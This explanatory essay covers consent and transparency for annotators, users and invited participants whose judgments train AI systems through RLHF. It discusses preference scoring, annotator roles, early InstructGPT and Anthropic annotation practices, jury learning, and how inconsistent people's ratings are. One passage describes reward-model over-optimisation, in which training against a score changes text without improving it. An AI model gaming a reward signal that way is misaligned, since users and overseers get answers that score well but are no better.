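# Consent and transparency when people's judgments teach AI systems human values

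## How do human judgments become part of an AI system?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a vast amount of existing writing, in a stage developers call pre-training. At this point the model is fluent but not yet a good assistant, because it reproduces the abuse and errors in that writing. So developers train it further, and much of this training uses human judgments. People decide which of two answers is better, whether an answer is harmful, or what a good answer would have contained, and the developer adjusts the model to fit. As a result, the opinions of comparatively few people affect how a chatbot replies to everyone who uses it.

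Contributors, the people whose judgments developers use to train or test an AI system, take part on very different terms. Annotators are paid, and many work through a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages them for AI developers. The Chinese news article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 凤凰网, 2026) describes a former content marketer, who goes by Katya, who took such work with the vendor Mercor. In one project she rated conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. She judged how well the chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was right.

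Users can contribute judgments while using a chatbot for everyday tasks. For example, someone who asks for a recipe and finds the answer useless might press the thumbs-down button beneath it. The company can keep that press as user feedback, which includes ratings, reactions and any other behaviour recorded as a signal about its product's answers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says its sources of human feedback include users, if their data settings allow it, as well as AI trainers, employees and red teamers (people who attack a system on purpose to find its faults).

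Invited participants are members of the public whom a company or research project asks directly for their moral views. A participant might read a proposed rule, such as one that a chatbot should never take sides on abortion, and vote to agree, disagree or pass. The vote is about how the system should behave in general, whereas Katya's ratings were about particular conversations that had already happened.

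People from different groups can contribute to the same record. A user in Malaysia wrote half of a conversation and Katya graded the other half, so the terms on which the user chatted matter as well as Katya's contract.

### From a comparison to a trained model

The main way to train AI systems on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) explains that RLHF is used because people can often recognise a good answer, even though writing a formula for one is extremely hard.

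Suppose a user asks an AI model whether to tell a friend that the friend's husband is having an affair. The model writes two answers. Answer A advises telling her. Answer B sets out what could go wrong either way and leaves the decision to the user. An annotator picks A, and the record of that choice is a preference label. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes the format for customers who tune a Gemini model on their own data. Each example contains a prompt, two responses, and an indication of which response is preferred. This format doesn't include the annotator's reasons. She may have picked A because she thinks friends owe each other the truth, or just because B was too long.

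*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the process into four steps. First, annotators rank possible answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several annotators judged the same answers, the developer then combines their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. Next, the developer uses the results to build a reward model, a separate model that scores any answer by predicting how highly people would rate it. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

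The reward model scores more answers than annotators do. Annotators can read only so many, whereas a reward model can score any text, including answers to questions that no annotator saw. In the last step, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the language model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output). This cycle repeats with no person involved. The language model therefore learns from predictions of human judgments, including predictions about answers that no person judged. For this reason, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, treat a reward model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate representation of human values.

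### From labels to scores

A reward model needs some rule that links scores to choices. The usual one, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking things on the basis of paired comparisons. If answer A has the score rA and answer B has the score rB, the chance that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

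where exp is the exponential function. Let A score 1.2 and B score 0.4. The gap is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.449, and 1/1.449 is about 0.69, so the model predicts that A wins 69 per cent of the time. Equal scores give 50 per cent. Only the gap counts: scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69 per cent. A score on its own therefore does not measure how good an answer is. It has meaning only beside the score of a rival answer to the same question.

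In training, the developer uses the labels to find the scores. The procedure starts from more or less arbitrary scores and adjusts them until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. The more unexpected a label is, the more it moves the gap between two scores. When A's score is 0.8 above B's, the model gives A a 69 per cent chance of being chosen, so another label for A pushes the gap up in proportion to 1 − 0.69, or 0.31, while a label for B pushes it down in proportion to 0.69.

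Suppose 100 people compare the two answers about the affair, and 60 choose A while 40 choose B. Let p be the predicted chance of A. The 60 labels for A push the gap between the scores up with a total force of 60 × (1 − p), and the 40 for B push it down with a force of 40 × p. These forces balance at p = 0.6, where the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. At this point, anyone with the formula and the two scores could still recover the 60–40 split.

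In the next step, a system that simply maximises the score gives everyone answer A every time, because A scores higher. It would do the same after a 51–49 split, where the gap in scores is about 0.04, or a 99–1 split, where the gap is about 4.6. The 40 people who chose B therefore affect the reward model's scores but not what the chatbot writes.

Real training is usually a little less extreme than this, because developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the model's starting point. The weight of that penalty determines how often the trained model still gives the minority's answer. If the starting model was equally likely to give A or B, and no other answers exist, then with a penalty weight of 1 the fully trained model gives A 60 per cent of the time, which happens to match the vote. With a weight of 0.1, it gives A about 98 per cent of the time. The developer chooses the weight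 without the annotators' involvement, generally for engineering reasons.

The fitted gap also can't show how strongly people held their views, and no choice of penalty can fix that. A 60–40 split gives a gap of 0.41 whether it comes from 60 people firmly committed to honesty and 40 firmly committed to discretion, or from 100 people who hardly cared and might have answered differently the next day.

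A developer can also discard annotators' disagreement before any scoring begins. Coyne contrasts passing on a bare verdict (A won) with passing on a proportion (60 per cent chose A). In his account, the right choice depends on whether the annotators stand in for the developer, supply evidence, or exercise some authority of their own. A bare verdict makes sense if disagreement is just noise around a right answer, but not if the developer wants to learn how opinion is spread across a community.

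### Methods that move the human contribution

Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the last two of Coyne's steps, the reward model and the reinforcement learning that depends on it. DPO uses the same labels to adjust the language model itself, making preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so. The annotator still reads two answers and picks one, and she ought to know the same things beforehand under either method.

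Human labels are expensive, so developers also use language models instead of human annotators to compare answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer to another with the probability that an AI system does. It reports that this can match training on human labels for summarising and dialogue, at much lower cost. Its main example is Constitutional AI, a method the developer Anthropic introduced in 2022, in which people write a list of principles and a model uses them to judge answers.

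Human values still enter, but through whoever drafted the principles and any earlier human judgments that shaped the model now doing the rating. The drafters may be a handful of employees, or they may be working from the votes of invited participants. If the consent of contributors matters, it matters at these points too, though fewer people are involved and any employees among them are presumably well aware of what they are doing.

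Some tasks don't require anyone's opinion. A program can check whether code runs or a sum is correct, and the result can serve directly as the reward. Most requests to a chatbot, including the question about the affair, can't be checked this way.

### How much developers still rely on people

Anthropic still uses human labels, even though it trains its models toward the values in a written constitution. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes both this training and the company's use of workers, engaged through data work platforms, for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

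Other developers report much the same. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) both list human-preference data among the material for the later training of Gemini 3 Pro models. The second adds that Google trains models on users' chats with its Gemini apps. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes data that the company and its vendors create, some of it with experienced professionals, and interactions with products such as ChatGPT, which the company may use unless users opt out. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information from users, human trainers and researchers among the sources.

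These statements establish that the largest developers still use human contributions, but they are much weaker evidence of how much. None gives the number of preference labels or the share of ratings that came from people rather than models. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra does not mention preference labels, so a reader cannot tell whether a user's thumbs-down affected the model.

The revenue of Mercor, one of several data vendors, gives a rough idea of scale. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70 per cent on a year earlier, and about 91 per cent of it came from companies that build large AI models. The Information reported these figures from a financial document, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarised them for Chinese readers. Mercor passes roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, which would be about $400 million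 in six months. That sum covers all of its data work, including writing and testing, and outsiders can't tell how much of it paid for ratings. According to 凤凰网, Mercor counts about 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week.

The work has become more skilled. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters advertising that rate to attorneys for teaching and grading models. Katya's first project at Mercor was also this newer kind of work. Several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of the criteria that made the answer ideal. A single task took hours. AI companies pay professionals to write these criteria because no objective test exists for a good financial analysis or a good piece of advertising copy.

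Unlike a preference label, a list like this contains reasons, or at least standards, so a developer can use it to grade any number of later answers without going back to its author. One copywriter's idea of good copy may then influence the system more than a thousand quick choices between two answers.

Some researchers expect the demand for human feedback to shrink for certain tasks, as models learn in simulated software environments where they can check whether they have completed a task. Mercor seems to take this prospect seriously. In July 2026, it announced the purchase of Deeptune, a start-up that designs such environments. But it is also planning an office in Asia and hopes to win clients including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, so it probably expects human judgments to keep some value in the near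 term.

### Why the collecting does not stop

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* describes offline RLHF, in which the developer uses only a fixed set of labels. In online RLHF, the developer collects more labels during training.

The reason to gather more comparisons is that a reward model is most reliable for answers similar to those people have compared, and its scores for other answers are guesses. Training changes the language model, so its answers become less like the ones people compared. Eventually the scores stop being a good guide, and further training against them changes the text without improving it. Lambert and colleagues list this over-optimisation among the known problems of RLHF. New comparisons between the model's current answers make the scores reliable again, until the model has changed further.

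Products also change. Once people want a chatbot to draft contracts, labels on how politely it explains recipes are of little use, and the developer needs judgments from lawyers. As a result, annotators get short, unpredictable projects. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined and never resumed. The offer to rate conversations, an entirely different job, came soon afterwards.

People's preferences also change with experience. But as Lambert and colleagues point out, the mathematics of reinforcement learning was developed for problems in which the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. A reply that impressed people in 2023 may seem padded to them now, but a reward model fitted to the older labels would still score it highly.

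Users are a convenient source of judgments because they are in steady supply, and a company can use their reactions to train a chatbot that is already live. Companies now collect training data until very close to release. OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest collection date for GPT-6 Astra's training data, four weeks before the model went on the EU market. That date covers data of every kind, so it does not show when the last human rating was collected.

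When judgments are collected continuously, it is harder to tell what a contributor has agreed to. Labels can remain in use after the project that produced them ends. An annotator who compares answers for one chatbot in March may have helped train a different one by November without being told.

### What informed consent and transparency require

Informed consent is voluntary agreement by a person who knows and understands what they are agreeing to. A contributor can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

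Disclosure means that whoever asks for a judgment explains that it will be used to train or test an AI system, roughly how, and for whom. Understanding is separate, because people can accept twenty pages of terms without taking any of them in. It is also hard to achieve in this field, because choosing A over B feels like giving an opinion on two pieces of text. People who don't know how a reward model works may not realize that their choice could change the system's replies to strangers, on questions they have never seen.

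Voluntariness means that the person could realistically have said no. Much depends on what they would lose by refusing. An annotator may lose income needed for rent, and a user may lose a handy feature. An invited participant can usually just close the page.

The agreement must also be for a specific purpose. A person who agrees to help improve one chatbot's tone has not agreed to every later product the company might build with the same labels. The person must also be able to withdraw. It is easy to stop giving judgments, but harder to take back past ones once the 60–40 split has become a gap of 0.41 in a reward model's scores and that model has been used to train a language model.

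Transparency, the disclosure of how a developer collects and uses judgments, overlaps with the first of these parts. A developer can be transparent to contributors, the people who do the judging, or to the public, through documents such as system cards and training summaries that regulators, journalists and researchers can read and criticise. Google says in its summary that human-preference data went into Gemini 3 Pro, but an annotator who compared two answers for that model may never have seen the summary, and could not have told from it whether her own labels were among the data. Conversely, a vendor could explain a project fully to its annotators under a confidentiality agreement, and the public would learn nothing. Only transparency to contributors can support their consent, and only if it comes before they give their judgments.

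## What role do developers give to an annotator's judgment?

An annotator can know that her ratings will train a chatbot without knowing what role the company gives her judgment. The company may want her to guess what its own staff would say, to report what she or her neighbours think, or to decide the question herself. Steve Coyne, of the University of Toronto, argues that developers rarely make clear which of these they want, although the choice affects whom they should hire, what they should ask and when they may ignore the answers.

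In the simplest role, an annotator stands in for the developer's researchers. The researchers can't read a hundred thousand answers, so the company hires people to judge them as the researchers would. A researcher who thinks an annotator got one wrong can overrule her, because her label was only meant to estimate the researcher's own view.

Annotators can also supply evidence. They may know a fact, such as whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine, or their judgments may indicate what a community believes or prefers. A researcher who disagrees with them then has a reason to reconsider. This role assumes that annotators have something to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) casts doubt on that assumption for many questions about values.

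An annotator's verdict has authority when it counts because of who gave it, whether or not it is correct. Such a verdict is itself a reason for the developer to act, as a vote in a legislature is, whereas evidence gives the developer a reason to believe something and leaves the developer to decide what to do. Coyne doesn't think a lone annotator could have this authority. A group might, if its members were a random or representative sample of the population and the developer had agreed to be bound by them.

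### The same lyric under each role

An annotator might be asked, "Is this answer offensive?" after a user requested the lyrics of a hit song that contains a slur and the chatbot printed them in full. The annotator isn't offended, but she thinks most people where she lives would be. She also knows that the company's policy is to quote published works exactly.

If her job is to extend the designers' judgments, she should answer no, because the policy treats exact quotation as acceptable. If her job is to supply evidence about the community, the right answer depends on why the company picked her. Coyne describes two ways of learning a community's views from annotators, which are finding people who are good at detecting those views and counting the reactions of a representative pool. An annotator hired as a detector should answer yes, since she believes most people would be offended. A member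 of a representative pool should answer no, because the company is counting individual reactions, including hers. If everyone in the pool guessed the majority view instead, the company would learn only what they believe about other people's views.

The company might treat offensiveness as a fact about whether the word harms the people it refers to. An annotator outside that group could then be poorly placed to judge, and her most accurate answer may be that she can't tell. Coyne argues that for questions like this, it matters more that a pool includes a wide range of people than that it matches the population's proportions, because those at risk of a harm are often the ones who can foresee it.

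An annotator with authority instead decides whether the chatbot should be able to print the word at all. She could vote to forbid it because children use the chatbot, even though the word doesn't offend her.

### Hiring, asking, checking and combining

The table sets out what Coyne thinks each role implies for the design of the work.

| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check | How to combine |
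|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the designers' own labels | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | See whether annotators agree with one another | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community | A representative pool, or good detectors of its views | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Don't penalise disagreement | Keep the proportions |
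| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Don't penalise disagreement | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is the usual starting point |

A developer can most easily undo its own plan when it checks annotators' work. Many companies mix in test items with answers already written by their staff, known as gold-standard labels, and drop annotators who miss too many. That makes sense when annotators are meant to extend the company's own judgment. But if the company wants to know what a community thinks, this check removes the people whose views it failed to anticipate. Measuring how often annotators agree with one another has a similar problem. Agreement is a good sign when there is one right answer, but annotators who faithfully represent a divided public will disagree.

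The case for combining annotators' judgments into a single verdict on factual questions rests on an old result about juries. If each annotator is right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 78 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven 92 per cent. But voting makes a poorly informed pool less accurate. If each annotator is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 25 per cent of the time. The result doesn't apply to questions with no right answer, because the majority has nothing to converge on.

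If developers treat annotators' judgments as having authority, majority rule has another justification, because people who lose one vote have some reason to accept the result if they can expect to win others. A small group that loses every time has much less reason to accept it, and philosophers disagree about whether it has any.

### Two early cases

Two of the first large uses of RLHF for general-purpose assistants, both from 2022, handled annotators quite differently. One was OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They drafted the annotators' instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

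The researchers also screened candidates for agreement with their own judgments. They flagged texts for sensitive content, such as violent or political material, and ranked several answers to each prompt by quality. Candidates did the same, and the researchers looked for people who matched them at least 75 per cent of the time, though they applied this cutoff loosely. They also scored the replies each candidate wrote to sensitive prompts, looking for an average of 6 out of 7. The company hired about 40 people through Upwork, a freelancing site, and the data vendor Scale AI.

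The researchers also decided which value should take priority when two conflicted. Annotators had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but the researchers reversed that order for the final tests of the model. This is acceptable if annotators are applying someone else's priorities, but it would be odd if they had authority over the result.

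Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, and the screening supports this better than the quotation does. Ouyang and colleagues name their own preferences as only one of several influences, listing the annotators' preferences first and also including those of the customers whose prompts they used. They say they aren't claiming that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

The screening's effect is hard to judge. OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them, and these annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. They agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the first group. But few of the prompts were contentious. Annotators marked only about 1 per cent of the reward model's training prompts as asking for a moral judgment. Two groups can agree about which summary of a news article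 is better and still disagree about the song lyric.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic say they mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would work about as well as a smaller, carefully checked dataset. Annotators held conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. To decide whom to keep, the researchers read samples of the conversations and looked for good writing and variety, reasoning that good writers would also judge well. They didn't filter annotators by agreement, and when they compared labels afterwards, they and the annotators agreed only about 63 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50.

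If a project used annotators to extend its researchers' judgment, 63 per cent agreement between the two groups would be close to failure. Coyne reads Anthropic's project as treating annotators' judgments as evidence, which makes the figure harder to interpret, because the annotators may have noticed things the researchers missed or may have been careless. Bai and colleagues report that annotators often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, so at least some of the disagreement was probably error.

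The annotators were also less free than "as they see fit" suggests. Anthropic gave them a page of expanded instructions for the helpfulness task, with sample replies marked as great or terrible. Under these instructions, the assistant should be polite and friendly, refuse highly inappropriate requests, and be humbler on sensitive questions. The researchers also announced tasks and discussed difficult cases with their regular annotators every day on Slack, a workplace chat service. These are sensible practices, but the judgments of an annotator who has read the page and followed the chat partly reflect Anthropic's opinion.

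Neither project's method of combining verdicts preserved much disagreement. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons had only one labeller each, because using more would have cost too much. Anthropic's interface let annotators show how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers used this only to throw out the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally.

### When the roles get mixed

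Coyne uses the term self-defeat for a process whose parts work against each other. In OpenAI's screening, for example, the company tested whether candidates agreed with its researchers, but also asked them which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for. Candidates might have such knowledge where the researchers may lack it, yet a candidate who recognised an insult the researchers had overlooked would have lost marks on the agreement test. Another example is Anthropic's Slack channel, although Coyne concedes that it may have been a practical necessity.

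Coyne allows that designers may themselves want to follow the community's standards, in which case annotators who extend the designers' judgment also report the community's views. OpenAI could use this as a defence, since Ouyang and colleagues said they wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. But the test should then have measured how well candidates knew those preferences, and agreement with a few researchers at one company is a poor measure of that.

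Fragmentation happens when instructions don't specify a role and annotators adopt different ones. Asked whether the lyric is offensive, one annotator applies company policy, another predicts public opinion and a third says how she feels. Their labels go into the same dataset, and a reward model fitted to them predicts a mixture that no one intended. People can also differ over values while playing the same role. *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, by Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, gives the example of a statement that blames immigrants for every problem, which some people would call hate speech and others a legitimate political opinion. When annotators disagree, their labels alone don't show whether they differed in role or in values.

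Coyne suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. This is plausible but untested, and disagreement among researchers themselves is a reason not to give it much weight. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, the researchers agreed with one another only 73 per cent of the time, the same rate as the InstructGPT annotators, though they presumably had a much clearer idea of what they were looking for. The InstructGPT instructions were also fuller than Coyne's short quotation from them implies. Those for the final tests defined each value with examples, and in borderline cases annotators were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from an assistant helping them. That question is at least clear, but the answer depends on the annotator's own taste, and the project had selected annotators for sharing the researchers' taste.

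Misattribution is a mismatch between the role a developer publicly says its annotators have and the role it gives them. For example, a company might announce that a panel of ordinary citizens decides what its chatbot may say about abortion, while its staff choose panellists who agree with them, write the options and drop inconvenient results. The company keeps control of the chatbot's answers but blames the panel when someone complains about one.

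Coyne compares this to agency laundering. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, uses the term for cases where someone hands an action to a technology or process, which obscures their own responsibility and keeps others from demanding an account when things go wrong. Neither 2022 paper is a good example, because OpenAI disclaimed any link to human values in general, and Bai and colleagues wrote that researchers shouldn't decide alone how released systems ought to behave and that they had avoided the question. The risk is greater for projects that claim a public mandate, such as Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside group chosen to be representative picked the principles for a model.

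### Juries that never meet

In jury learning, it is hard to tell whether developers are handing authority to annotators or exercising it themselves in a new way. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system for detecting toxic comments online. They took an existing dataset in which 17,280 people had rated comments, with five ratings per comment, and trained a model to predict how each person would rate a new comment. Whoever runs the system specifies traits such as gender, race or politics for the seats on a jury, usually of twelve. The software draws matching people from the dataset, predicts their votes, repeats this with 100 different juries and reports the median result.

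The researchers asked moderators of online communities to compose juries. In the sixteen juries they could analyse, the share of non-white members was on average 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators. The juries reversed about 14 per cent of a standard classifier's verdicts. Pairs of annotators disagreed about the reversed comments 46 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent for the others. So the choice of judges matters most where opinion is split, which fits the suspicion that the effect of screening was hard to see in InstructGPT because its prompts were mostly uncontroversial.

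Coyne classes jury learning as authority because its defenders appeal to who the jurors are, but the method seems to fall short of Coyne's own conditions for authority. The moderators picked jurors by trait and often gave extra seats to the groups that the comments attacked. They may have had excellent reasons, but the selection wasn't random and the resulting jury need not represent the public. The person in charge also isn't bound by the verdict and can try another jury after seeing it. Gordon and colleagues warn that platforms could use the method to escape blame for their moderation decisions, and they recommend publishing the make-up of each jury so that the people affected can object.

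### Can annotators hold authority without knowing it?

The jurors in that system also did not know they were jurors. They had rated comments for a study of how views of toxicity differ between groups, and other researchers later turned their ratings into votes. Coyne's conditions for authority concern how a developer selects annotators and whether it agrees to be bound, but not whether the annotators know about or consent to their role.

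One argument for requiring both goes further than Coyne does. David Enoch's *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011) argues that when I ask you to read my draft, whether my request gives you a reason to read it depends partly on what I intend. If authority works in a similar way, someone who thinks she is only comparing two pieces of text can't exercise it, because she doesn't intend to give anyone a reason to change a chatbot. The developer may still treat her choice as evidence and learn from it.

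A person who doesn't know that she is voting can't abstain, ask whom she represents or complain when the company ignores the result. One reply is that an office gives its holder powers whatever she has in mind, so an official's signature can be valid on a form she hasn't read. But the official knows that she holds an office and could refuse to sign.

Telling annotators that their choices train a model wouldn't be enough to disclose an authority role. Anthropic's 2022 instructions did roughly that, explaining that a neutral choice between two bad replies would help avoid teaching the AI bad behaviour. The annotators could infer that they were training something, but they had no reason to think they were deciding anything on the public's behalf, and they weren't. Annotators would learn more from Coyne's sample questions for the authority role, which ask what the system should be able to produce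 or address the annotator as a representative of the community. Coyne accepts that a developer's agreement to be bound is seldom explicit and may have to be inferred from its instructions. If those instructions hide the role, there is little sign that the developer agreed to it.

Coyne answers three other objections to the idea that annotators could have authority. One is that the word is too grand for people clicking on answers. Coyne's reply, which seems fair, is that authority means only an ability to give others somewhat binding reasons, even when they disagree.

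Another objection is that annotators judge answers against a standard, such as harmlessness, and so can only tell the developer which answers meet it. Coyne replies that many tasks are too open-ended to have such a standard, and that someone asked simply which answer she prefers may not be giving evidence about anything. But market researchers ask the same question, and nobody thinks their respondents are in charge. Whether respondents are in charge depends on what the company has committed to do with their replies.

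The hardest objection is that developers set up the whole process and annotators answer to them. Coyne points out that organisations can create bodies with power over themselves, as governments do with independent agencies. This shows that annotators could have authority, but it hardly shows that any do. The law usually protects independent agencies from dismissal for an unwelcome decision, but it gives no such protection to a contractor whose project can stop after two days.

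### Who should answer for the result

Few people would want annotators to have this power in every case. Arzberger and colleagues describe critics' worry that a few annotators, or whoever writes their guidelines, set the standards for everyone. Critics call this the "tyranny of the crowd worker".

Coyne gives two arguments for leaving decisions with developers. The first is that companies have a stake in how their products talk, which affects their reputation and may be their own speech, so they may reasonably choose a cheerful or formal tone without polling anyone. The second is that clear responsibility is valuable. Under extension, the developer remains responsible, so people who are harmed know whom to blame. Under evidence or authority, responsibility is more diffuse, because a company can say it had good grounds not to interfere. The drawback of extension is that a few unelected people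 impose their views on everyone else, and Coyne thinks this makes a case for democratic input into high-impact decisions.

A developer that delegates a decision to annotators may still be responsible for it. Gordon and colleagues hold that an organisation remains accountable for what its classifier does, whichever annotators were on the jury. The developer still chose to delegate the decision, chose who would make it, and chose to release the product afterwards.

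Coyne proposes matching the annotator's role to the question. The company can decide on tone, people who know about medicines should judge a dosage, and judging the song lyric requires evidence of community standards. A representative group with authority should decide political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. This example is awkward because a legitimate panel could vote to withhold a plain fact.

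This would mean separate instructions, pools and checks for different qualities of an answer. Even "helpful" covers several things, including correctness and length. Someone must then decide how much each quality counts when they conflict, and Coyne acknowledges that this decision raises the same choice of roles. Separating the qualities would also complicate annotators' consent, although Coyne doesn't pursue this. In one afternoon, an annotator might judge tone as the company would, report her own reaction to a lyric and cast a vote on politics. She might be happy to do the first but not the last, so if she had agreed only to "rate AI responses", she would not know what she was accepting.

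## Do the recorded judgments express values that people hold?

Survey researchers have doubted for decades that everyone who answers a question has a view to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times, and on several issues many seemed to be answering at random. They apparently had no view but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

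*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to AI training. It distinguishes non-attitudes from settled preferences, from preferences that people construct on the spot, and from artifacts of the task.

People with a settled preference give the same answer when asked again. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some of the pairs over several days. When seven of the eight listed facts favoured one patient, people mostly made the same choice each time.

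A constructed preference depends on what comes to mind at the time. In one of Ghafouri and colleagues' examples, a user asked a chatbot whether Kanye West was a good role model, and the chatbot declined to take a side. The same person scored this reply 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. It may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

One cited example of a non-attitude is a person who scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100. It is hard to think of any value that would produce those scores.

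An artifact is a judgment that reflects the task rather than what the person thinks of the answer. When one chatbot just repeated a user's question back, a participant rated the reply 47 once and 1 another time, presumably because they misunderstood the task or didn't read the reply. Wording can also produce artifacts. If two annotators are asked which reply is more "helpful", one might pick the more informative reply and the other the more comforting one, even though they may value information and comfort equally. Repeating the question wouldn't expose this problem, because each would give the same answer.

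### How often people contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies in their own conversations. For the other dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 people on Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each of them used their own values to rate the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Most of the requests were deliberately borderline.

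Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PluriHarms, 36 per cent of 673 pairs were inconsistent, as were 20 per cent of 683 pairs in PRISM. The PRISM figure is uncertain, because in a robustness check in the same paper, 55 per cent of nearly 44,000 pairs were inconsistent. That rate is higher probably because the check matched prompts but not replies, and two different replies to one prompt may well deserve different scores.

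Similar requests can also deserve different ratings. The PluriHarms pairs came from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of those, one request was plainly worse. The other three, which a single researcher judged equivalent, are a better test. People rated the two versions within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this difference as a preference constructed from surface wording, but someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor could firmly oppose nuclear accidents and still miss the danger in one version.

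The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which a person had scored the identical reply from the same model at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a real but unsettled view. They picked these cases for being inconsistent, so the 57 per cent classed as non-attitudes is not an estimate for all ratings. Eighteen of the cases were greetings, thanks and the like, and they classed all of these as non-attitudes. Only four concerned contested values, and they classed none of these as non-attitudes. Some of this pattern follows from their method, because they took the subject matter into account when classifying. Their clearest evidence of non-attitudes therefore concerns pleasantries, while on moral questions they mostly found people wavering.

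The kidney study is better evidence about moral questions. It analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session included the same six comparisons twice, in shuffled order. On average, people changed their answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. Choices between chatbot replies may be less stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small check in which ten people repeated 75 such comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply 68 per cent of the time. When they had first found one reply only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases.

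### What a consistency filter removes

A developer might drop annotators who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of requests and shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but both figures overstate the filter's effect.

Researchers sorted the requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each annotator, they divided the spread of her ratings within a theme by the spread in random sets of her ratings. A ratio near 1 means that her ratings were no more alike within a theme than across the whole dataset. Most annotators came out below 1, so their ratings had at least some structure. The researchers then split the annotators into a steadier half and a less steady half. The steadier half rated requests 13.19 points more harmful on average, so dropping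 the less steady half would raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points.

For the verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and checked whether most of them rated a request above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the steadier half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 requests, and drawing only from the less steady half changed it for 11. The 18.6 per cent seems to be the sum of the two. Filtering out the less steady half changes 17 verdicts, or about 11 per cent of the total. That is still a lot, but they don't report how many verdicts would change with a random half of the annotators, and some surely would.

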